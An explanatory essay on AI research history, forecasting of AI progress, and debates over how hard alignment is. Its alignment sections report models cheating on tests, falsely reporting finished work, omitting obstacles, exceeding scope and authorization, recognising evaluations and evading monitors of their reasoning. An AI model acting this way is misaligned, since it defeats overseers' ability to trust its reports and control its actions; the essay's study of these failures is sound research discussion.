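Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that nobody in the field regarded the single-layer machine as the final design. He also pointed out that people cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. These were fair replies, but Block had no method for training a deeper network, because nobody knew how to work out which hidden connections to change when it made a mistake.

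Money also mattered. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for his thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the US Office of Naval Research, which was Rosenblatt's main funder, told him the office had $40,000 or $50,000 to give. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it chose symbolic AI. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind his book with Minsky, partly because they thought neural networks were a waste of research money.

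When *Perceptrons* was published in 1969, little neural network research remained for it to discourage. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of funding in 1966 and moved to robotics, using symbolic methods. Another group, led by Bernard Widrow, had found that its learning method worked well for antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt continued his work with little money until his death in 1971.

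Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how proofs about one kind of network were taken to discredit neural networks in general. He argues that the harsher reading of the book *Perceptrons* became official because symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own funding and authorities. He points out that researchers at the time read the proofs in different ways, and that the field rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

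In his thesis, Olazaran argues that technical superiority cannot explain why a scientific dispute ends, because settling the dispute is how people decide which side was superior. His own interviews suggest otherwise. All three neural network groups had tried and failed to train deeper networks before Minsky and Papert's book came out. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. There were good reasons to put less money into neural networks in 1969, but it was a mistake to treat the unsolved problem of training deeper networks as if Minsky and Papert had proved it insoluble.

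In the 1980s researchers popularised a solution called back-propagation, which starts with the error at the output and works backwards through the network to calculate how much each connection contributed. A small network with hidden units then learned XOR in 2,232 training steps, or about 558 for each of the four possible pairs of inputs. Papert remarked that a believer could take this as proof that neural networks were alive, and a sceptic could add "But barely." Léon Bottou, who wrote the foreword to the 2017 reissue of *Perceptrons*, thinks people should ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network research still lacks, rather than whether the book killed the research.

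### Rules and statistics in speech recognition

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, recommended that speech recognition systems use many more kinds of knowledge, from the properties of sounds to the meaning of sentences. ARPA then paid several laboratories to try this. At Carnegie Mellon University, the Hearsay system had separate modules for different kinds of knowledge, which worked together on each sentence.

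Two graduate students at the same university, Jim and Janet Baker, built a much simpler system called Dragon. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden states, such as the successive sounds of a word. Each state has a probability of producing each possible microphone signal and a probability of leading to each possible next state. The computer estimates these probabilities from recordings.

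IBM started a speech group in 1972 and took a similar approach. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls how the group he led stated the problem:

best sentence = the W with the largest P(A | W) × P(W)

A is the recorded sound and W is a possible sentence. P(A | W) is the probability that somebody saying W would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W. Suppose a recording fits "they sell I scream" slightly better than "they sell ice cream", with probabilities in the ratio 5 to 4. If people say "they sell ice cream" a thousand times as often, the computer will easily choose it.

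IBM estimated P(W) by counting how often each word followed the two words before it in a large collection of text. Some valid three-word combinations never appeared there and would have had a probability of zero, so the group blended in counts for word pairs and single words.

Linguists objected that no human language follows rules this simple. They were right about language, but the model only had to be accurate enough to choose between possible sentences. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) makes this distinction between describing language and approximating it.

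Researchers using the statistical approach had better luck with funding than Rosenblatt did. The Bakers worked within ARPA's programme, and IBM paid for its own research. IBM's managers worried that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and somebody suggested speech recognition would use a lot of it.

ARPA's programme ended in 1976, and people still disagree about which approach did best. According to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met ARPA's goal with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best system and puts Harpy among those that used templates and hand-written rules. Huang and his co-authors, Jim Baker and Raj Reddy, instead group Harpy with Dragon because both searched a single model for the best overall match. Neither account is neutral, since Jelinek's group later hired the Bakers,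 who developed Dragon, and Reddy led the group that built Harpy.

ARPA's test was also fairly easy. Jelinek measured the difficulty of such tests by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a system must choose between at each point. He put it at 2 for ARPA's sentences and 7 for those in IBM's first task.

Years of further testing settled the dispute. By 1984 IBM had a system based on hidden Markov models that could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time, if the speaker had trained it beforehand and paused between words. DARPA later paid for regular evaluations that measured the percentage of words each system got wrong. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx-II, which also used hidden Markov models, had the highest accuracy in 1992. Large shared collections of recordings also helped by giving researchers training material and a common test.

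Jelinek and his colleagues were "sure" that a grammatical approach would beat counting words. They also tried adding information about parts of speech, which didn't help. Their results are more convincing because they had hoped grammar would help.

### Neural networks and the 2012 ImageNet contest

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues used back-propagation to train a convolutional neural network to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner.

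Most vision researchers preferred to design the patterns themselves. One popular method, SIFT, describes a small patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. Another program then learned to recognise objects from these descriptions. Both sides therefore used machine learning but disagreed about how much of the system people should design.

The ImageNet competition gave researchers with different approaches to image recognition a common test. Entrants trained their systems on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then had the systems label new photographs, with five guesses for each. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet. It missed the right label on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team.

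The effect on the field was immediate. For *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), Cardon, Cointet and Mazières interviewed a vision researcher who remembered the error rates a little differently, as 17% for Hinton's team and 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68% for its closest rivals. The leading groups had been competing over fractions of a percentage point, and a newcomer had beaten them by about ten points. The researcher also recalled that when somebody asked Krizhevsky whether his network could cope if the image moved, Krizhevsky didn't understand the question, so LeCun answered from the back of the room.

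In the same account, LeCun said the winning networks were exactly the same as his from the 1980s. He was exaggerating, because AlexNet also used newer techniques, but the basic design was over 20 years old.

Funders had less power over this dispute. A Canadian research institute, CIFAR, had supported a small neural network programme under Hinton since 2004. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics processors sold for video games, so the group didn't have to persuade an agency to buy it a large computer. The winners also benefited a good deal from mainstream vision research, since a vision researcher, Fei-Fei Li, had led the work on ImageNet.

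### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that disputes of this kind tend to end the same way. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system. The system works better at first, and they enjoy the work, but progress slows. Eventually somebody overtakes them with a general method that makes better use of computation. Sutton thinks the underlying reason is that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power.

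His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to copy human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs beat champion Go players by combining search with learning from games against themselves.

Speech recognition fits Sutton's lesson well over several decades, though he makes the statistical side's victory in the 1970s sound clearer than it was. Computer vision also fits. The perceptron dispute, which he doesn't discuss, fits less well. Neural networks did eventually win with the help of far more computing power, but no amount of it would have let a network without hidden units learn XOR. Researchers also had to find a way to train deeper networks. Symbolic AI, for its part, made heavy use of search, which Sutton counts, along with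 learning, as one of the two best ways to use computing power.

Critics often object that Sutton chose his examples after the winning methods were known. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computing power and general methods keep winning, but asks for which problems this is true. All four of Sutton's examples had either exact rules or plenty of data, so the lesson may not apply to problems with neither.

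The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* cites a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles. But this is better evidence of what vision researchers came to believe than of whether they were right, because reviewers mostly accept the kind of work they already favour.

The phrase "in the long run" also makes the lesson hard to disprove, because if a hand-designed system is ahead today, a supporter can always say that it will be overtaken later. A researcher who decided in 1970 to work only on deep neural networks would have been right, but might have retired before anybody could show it.

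Others object that the winning systems contain plenty of human design. Speech recognisers used pronunciation dictionaries and hand-designed ways of summarising sound. When neural networks improved them after 2010, engineers at first kept the hidden Markov models and replaced only one part. Convolutional networks also have a human idea built in, that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

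Sutton accepts this last example, and says that modern vision systems use "only" convolution and a few similar assumptions. His claim is easier to defend if it is about which kinds of knowledge are worth building in. Building in the assumption that objects can move still lets a network learn from more data, while a hand-written description of a cat's ear may limit it once there are enough photographs of cats. It is often hard to know in advance which kind of knowledge you have.

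### The hardware lottery

Sutton treats computing power as a resource every approach can use if its researchers are sensible. But a computer may suit one approach much better than another. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Most of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that a computer could do at the same time. Ordinary processors in the 1980s and 1990s worked through instructions one by one and had to keep fetching numbers from memory. Graphics processors do many simple calculations at once because video games need this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another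 team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Software also helped symbolic AI. Until the mid-1990s, most AI students learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical rules well but are awkward for neural networks.

Hooker's argument explains much of the delay after back-propagation became popular, but not why symbolic AI failed to solve speech and vision in the meantime. By her own account, ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, so symbolic researchers had 30 years of rapidly improving machines that suited their methods, as well as the most popular programming languages.

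Hooker worries that the hardware lottery now favours neural networks. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that are already commercially successful. This may have held back the capsule network, which Hinton and two colleagues proposed in 2017 to help a system recognise how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips used for AI. The idea may also not have been very good, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an approach would have done on different hardware.

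*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the networks behind LLMs. Chips designed for them could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model drafts many words at once and then improves them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. This is probably easier for a researcher at a company that designs its own chips than for one at a university.

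### When should a rejected idea get another chance?

In all three disputes, a minority was right for decades while most of the field thought it was wrong. But the minority was sometimes larger than people remember. Cardon and colleagues found that neural network papers had overtaken symbolic AI papers in citations by the mid-1990s, well before the ImageNet result.

They also show that an approach can fail with one amount of computing power and succeed with another. An early failure is therefore weak evidence against an idea if its supporters can name what was missing and it is getting cheaper. Neural network researchers could do this by the early 1980s, when some were calling for machines that did many calculations at once. Supporters who only ask for more time have a weaker case. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had lost count of the researchers who promised success with one more year and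 another million dollars.

We should be careful about generalizing from these cases, because historians didn't choose them at random. Olazaran says the perceptron dispute interested him especially because the losing side came back. Suppose a field rejects 100 approaches and five of them later succeed. If historians write about those five and only one of the other 95, a reader will think that five out of six rejected approaches later succeed, when the true figure is one in 20.

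There are few well-known accounts of approaches that failed and never recovered. Hooker briefly mentions the Connection Machine, an unusual parallel computer of the 1980s whose maker went bankrupt after ARPA's money ran out, and a Japanese government project to build computers for logic programming. Nobody has a good count of the smaller projects that ended when their grants weren't renewed. Without that count, the fact that people once dismissed neural networks gives little support to ideas that researchers' colleagues dismiss today, such as world models or neurosymbolic systems.

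## How well do experts judge how hard an AI problem is?

Experts have often misjudged how hard AI problems are, in both directions. Several founders of the field expected machines to match people within about 20 years. Recent forecasters have more often overestimated the difficulty, at least of benchmarks, expecting models to take years to reach scores they reached in months. The difficulty of alignment is harder to judge because experts also disagree about what would count as progress.

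### Why difficulty is hard to judge

People tend to judge a task by how much effort it takes them. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this habit misleads AI researchers. Computers mastered chess long before any robot could walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into people. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

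Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for about a billion years, while abstract reasoning is recent. We see and move without noticing the work involved, so we leave it out when we estimate how hard a task is. The expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs built from rules that human specialists wrote down, had the same problem. The specialists left out the common sense they used without thinking, and the programs often failed on unfamiliar cases.

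Moravec's paradox is a good warning but not a reliable way to forecast. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and chatbots became good at it soon afterwards. LLMs could learn from an enormous written record of people talking to each other. There is no comparable record of how people use their hands, which may partly explain why robots have improved more slowly.

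Another difficulty is that a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. If the right answer in a reading test is usually the sentence that shares the most words with the question, a program could score well by counting shared words. By 2021 the best systems had beaten human scores on several well-known language tests, and news outlets announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell argues in response that many of these tests allowed such shortcuts.

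The names researchers give to programs and tests make the problem worse. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who calls the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead a lot of people, including himself. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and then trying to convince somebody that it understands anything. Mitchell thinks researchers make the same mistake when they name a test "reading comprehension".

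The difficulty of a problem also depends on methods that nobody has invented yet. AI researchers often can't list the remaining steps and estimate how long each will take, as a builder can with a house. In 1969, for example, nobody knew how to train a neural network with hidden units, so nobody could say whether the solution was five years away or fifty.

Early success is weak evidence of how long that list is. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Self-driving cars are a milder example. In 2016 Business Insider predicted 10 million of them by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Waymo has since shown that the problem was solvable, but both forecasts were far too early.

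### The early predictions

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which launched AI as a field. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and thought ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They badly underestimated the work ahead, though they didn't promise to solve AI in two months, as people sometimes remember. At the workshop's 50th anniversary, McCarthy said that "AI was harder than we thought".

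Others made bolder predictions. Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Mitchell dates this to 1960, but other writers usually cite Simon's 1965 book, so his deadline was either 1980 or 1985. In 1961 Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. A few years later Minsky said that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

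Another of Simon's remarks helps explain his mistake. He said that everything interesting in thinking takes longer than 100 milliseconds, about the time you need to recognise your mother. He therefore left perception almost entirely out of the problem, and it turned out to be one of the hardest parts.

Mitchell chose these predictions because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are too optimistic. They were also too vague to score properly, because none of the three men gave a probability and "substantially solved" could mean many things.

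### Forecasts that people can check

Forecasts with a number and a date are better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In late 2025 it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

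The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The median forecast for 2030 was about five years too slow.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because it comes from one set of problems. The test's organisers keep changing the set, and models may do worse on later ones. A reader of the institute's post added that the set had only 15 problems. When the institute asked its question, the four best models had solved one problem each, and two of them had solved the same one. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, so it was too low by about three.

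The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

A different group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of that year. Most had heard about the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were much more excited about AI than most researchers. The median forecasts were:

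| Test | Score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

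These are good forecasts, given how far the scores moved. The starting figures make the mathematics and software forecasts look slightly more impressive than they were, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the scores to 24% in mathematics and 71.7% in software around the time of the survey. The largest error was on Cybench. Some forecasters had relied on how hard the tasks sounded instead of extending the trend in earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would draw attention to how useful the models could be to hackers. This second group may have judged the difficulty of the tasks quite well but misjudged what companies would publish.

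Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They knew that companies were working hard to improve their scores on this test, and they expected the rapid gains to continue until models solved almost all of its problems.

The same people were much worse at predicting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern about technology. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the tests about as well as those who expected it later.

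Simon's prediction and those of Epoch AI's forecasters are too different to show that experts have gone from being too optimistic to being too cautious. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do everything people can within 20 years, and he had no trend to extend. Epoch AI's forecasters predicted five scores one year ahead and could look up the previous results. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field still has few forecasts with known outcomes, so nobody can say how far to trust experts on larger questions.

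AI may help solve a major mathematics problem sooner than experts expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned a claimed proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, apparently produced with Claude. He hadn't yet examined it, and mathematicians will need to check that the theorem stated in the computer-readable proof is the Riemann hypothesis.

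### How fast the hard tests fell

Researchers usually build a new test because models have become too good at the old ones. Sarma and colleagues say that models often reach top scores on leading tests within two years. Recently it has taken less time.

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems meant to be difficult even for research mathematicians. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The corrections may have raised scores, because a model can't match a wrong answer key, but they cannot account for most of the difference.

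ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's series of puzzles, consists of simple two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to work out. In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. Less than six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra's 62.7% is from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It lets the model select notes to carry forward. With a second harness, called a provider adapter, Astra scored 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the 99.9% may better indicate what Astra can do when its developer sets it up well.

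OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other shortened the record of its previous work so that it could continue for longer. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. A system can therefore fail a test even though it has the ability being tested, just as it can pass without that ability. An expert who looked only at the official scores would have overestimated how hard the games were for AI.

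None of this shows that AI is equally good at open-ended work. A FrontierMath problem has an answer that a computer can check, and somebody has already decided that it is worth solving. Researchers have to choose their own questions, and may not know for years whether they chose well. Epoch AI similarly points out that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback. A researcher at an AI company may have to run several projects at once and work with millions of lines of code. A model that beats human experts on RE-Bench might still be poor at that job.

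Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate expected by people who think AGI is near, but more useful at the rate expected by people who think it is far away. Epoch AI largely agrees. Revenue figures seem to count against this view, since they suggest that customers find the models useful. But companies can earn a great deal from models that do short, well-defined tasks, so revenue doesn't show how well those models do longer ones.

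### How hard is alignment?

With FrontierMath, everyone at least agreed on what a solution would look like. It is much harder to say when a very capable AI system is safe. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios, and the company would do different research in each:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely sufficient. These include training on people's ratings and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on a written set of principles. Researchers could then concentrate on misuse and on the effects of automation.
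- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort could prevent it. If the problem is at the easier end, Anthropic would keep improving methods such as Constitutional AI. At the harder end, its best hope would be mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the computations inside a neural network do.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is much more capable than people. Researchers should then collect evidence that safety methods fail, and use it to persuade the world not to build such systems.

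Anthropic warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. This makes good news hard to interpret. Suppose you think the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely, and you expect today's safety methods to work on today's models with a probability of 95% in the optimistic scenario and 80% in the pessimistic one. If the methods do work, the probability of the optimistic scenario rises only from 50% to 54%. To learn more, you would need a test whose result depends more strongly on which scenario is true.

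### The evidence that alignment is manageable

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems, one at a time. The problems included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Five automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier work, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. It then saw the scores and tried again.

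The team measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the automated researchers closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The methods worked on larger models too.

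Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the automated figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, automated researchers did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

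In another experiment, more directly relevant to future systems, the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised its score to 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. If each generation of AI can do most of the work of aligning the next, alignment may be manageable even if people working alone could not solve it.

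All of this concerns problems that researchers have already identified and know how to measure. An automated researcher has nothing to improve if nobody has written a test for the failure. The team also found that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The cheating did little harm, but the researchers admit that their systems didn't do much to hide it.

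### The argument that it is harder than it looks

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, make the opposing case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is deliberately sabotaging it.

Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear standard of success. A fuzzy task has no such standard, and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since almost anyone can say whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, because an AI system trained on those judgements will learn to make mistakes that people approve of.

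One such task is deciding what a test result means. A company can't let a powerful system risk causing a disaster just to see what happens, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on weaker models. Another is combining several pieces of evidence. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they all fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model can detect that it is being tested, all three will miss it one time in ten.

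Scientists make errors of judgement too, and usually discover them later. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers will always have time to discover their errors, because a company could release a dangerous system first.

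They cite some worrying behaviour in current models. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task in 29% of cases. People can still catch most errors like these fairly easily. The prediction that future errors will be harder to catch is plausible, but it is based more on argument than on measurement.

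The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, and chose problems that have tests partly for that reason. The main question is how much of alignment consists of such problems. The automated results should be very encouraging to someone who thinks dangerous behaviour will first appear in mild, measurable forms, but much less so to someone who expects the most dangerous behaviour to appear only in systems that can hide it.

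### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced this question in practice in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

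OpenAI found the problem before the public release and soon had a model it was willing to sell, which is how safety testing should work. But the official safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports in passages quoted by thezvi that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault.

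GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become less trustworthy. That worry is reasonable, but it depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

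OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This probably made the training safer because it limits what a badly behaved model can do, but it doesn't make the model behave better.

Slow feedback could become a problem even for failures that researchers know how to measure. Chen and colleagues were able to test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Capabilities research often gets feedback sooner, so alignment could fall behind even as it improves.

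## How well can researchers pick the better idea before testing it?

Researchers usually have more ideas than they can test, so they have to guess which ones are worth testing. Few experiments have measured how well they guess. In the most direct one, experts who read descriptions of two plausible ideas did no better than chance at picking the better one. The best AI systems now seem at least as good as experts at improving a method through repeated experiments, but other AI systems rarely propose the approaches that researchers later choose. None of these studies tested anyone's judgement of a whole research direction.

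### Choosing between two ideas

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas that researchers had already compared in a conference paper, such as two ways of making a chatbot break its own rules. A language model wrote a description of each idea that left out the results. Each pair had been compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that had done better on most of them.

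The team asked 25 experts in natural language processing to pick the better idea in each of 45 pairs. It sorted the pairs into five topics, including reasoning and AI agents, and gave each topic to five experts. About two thirds of the experts had published papers on their topic. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five chose the right idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

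With so few pairs, luck matters a lot. If the experts were guessing, the standard error of their score would be:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.075

A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, or 15 percentage points, so the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. They may have had some skill, but their accuracy was probably below 75%.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the best expert on each topic. Together these five people scored 60.0%, but that is no evidence of skill, because the team used the same pairs to choose the experts and to measure their accuracy. If each topic had nine pairs, and five people tossed a coin for every answer, the top scorer would get about 69% right on average.

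The experts didn't agree with each other much either. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even people who toss coins will often match it. Five coins can land in 32 ways. All five agree in 2 of these, four agree in 10, and three agree in 20. The average number in the majority is:

(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / 32 ≈ 3.44 out of 5, or 68.8%

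The experts were only about a fifth of the way from there to complete agreement.

AI systems can learn to tell fairly well from descriptions which of two ideas will win. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It then chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% before the extra training. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached 77.1% on a different set of pairs with a much smaller model. The descriptions evidently contain useful clues that the experts missed.

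Some of those clues may have little to do with the quality of the idea. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to older ones, so a model could do well by picking the description that sounds like the paper's own proposal. Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind and found, for example, that their system did not simply favour newer ideas or those with a famous laboratory's name attached. But they accept that it may use other shortcuts they didn't find.

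Unpublished research is a better test. Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons from a project in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea. The trained system picked 21 of the 33 winners, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The system's lead over the experts is also uncertain, because its score of 64.4% on their 45 pairs amounts to only seven more right answers than the experts' majority vote.

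The study may also understate how well researchers can pick the better idea. Nine minutes is not long, and a researcher making a real decision could ask a colleague or run a small experiment first. The 45 pairs were also harder than usual, since the trained system did much worse on them than on the full set. And every idea was good enough for somebody to include it in a published comparison. Researchers reject many ideas before that point, and someone who is bad at ranking two decent ideas could still be good at spotting hopeless ones.

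The experts did make one recognisable mistake. When the more mathematical of the two ideas was the worse one, they often chose it anyway.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers usually choose ideas one after another, using the result of each experiment to decide what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well people and 20 AI models do this. They kept their eight tasks secret but published a similar example, in which the researcher has to choose the best web pages for training a small language model in nine languages.

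Someone who writes code quickly can test more ideas, which would make their taste look better than it is. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore split the work into two roles. The Researcher, either a person or the AI model under test, describes an experiment in words and interprets the result. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor and must finish within 120 hours.

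The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn use the weaker attempt's final score and check when the stronger attempt first reached it.

The baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. This is a demanding standard because a model has to beat the best expert attempt rather than a typical one.

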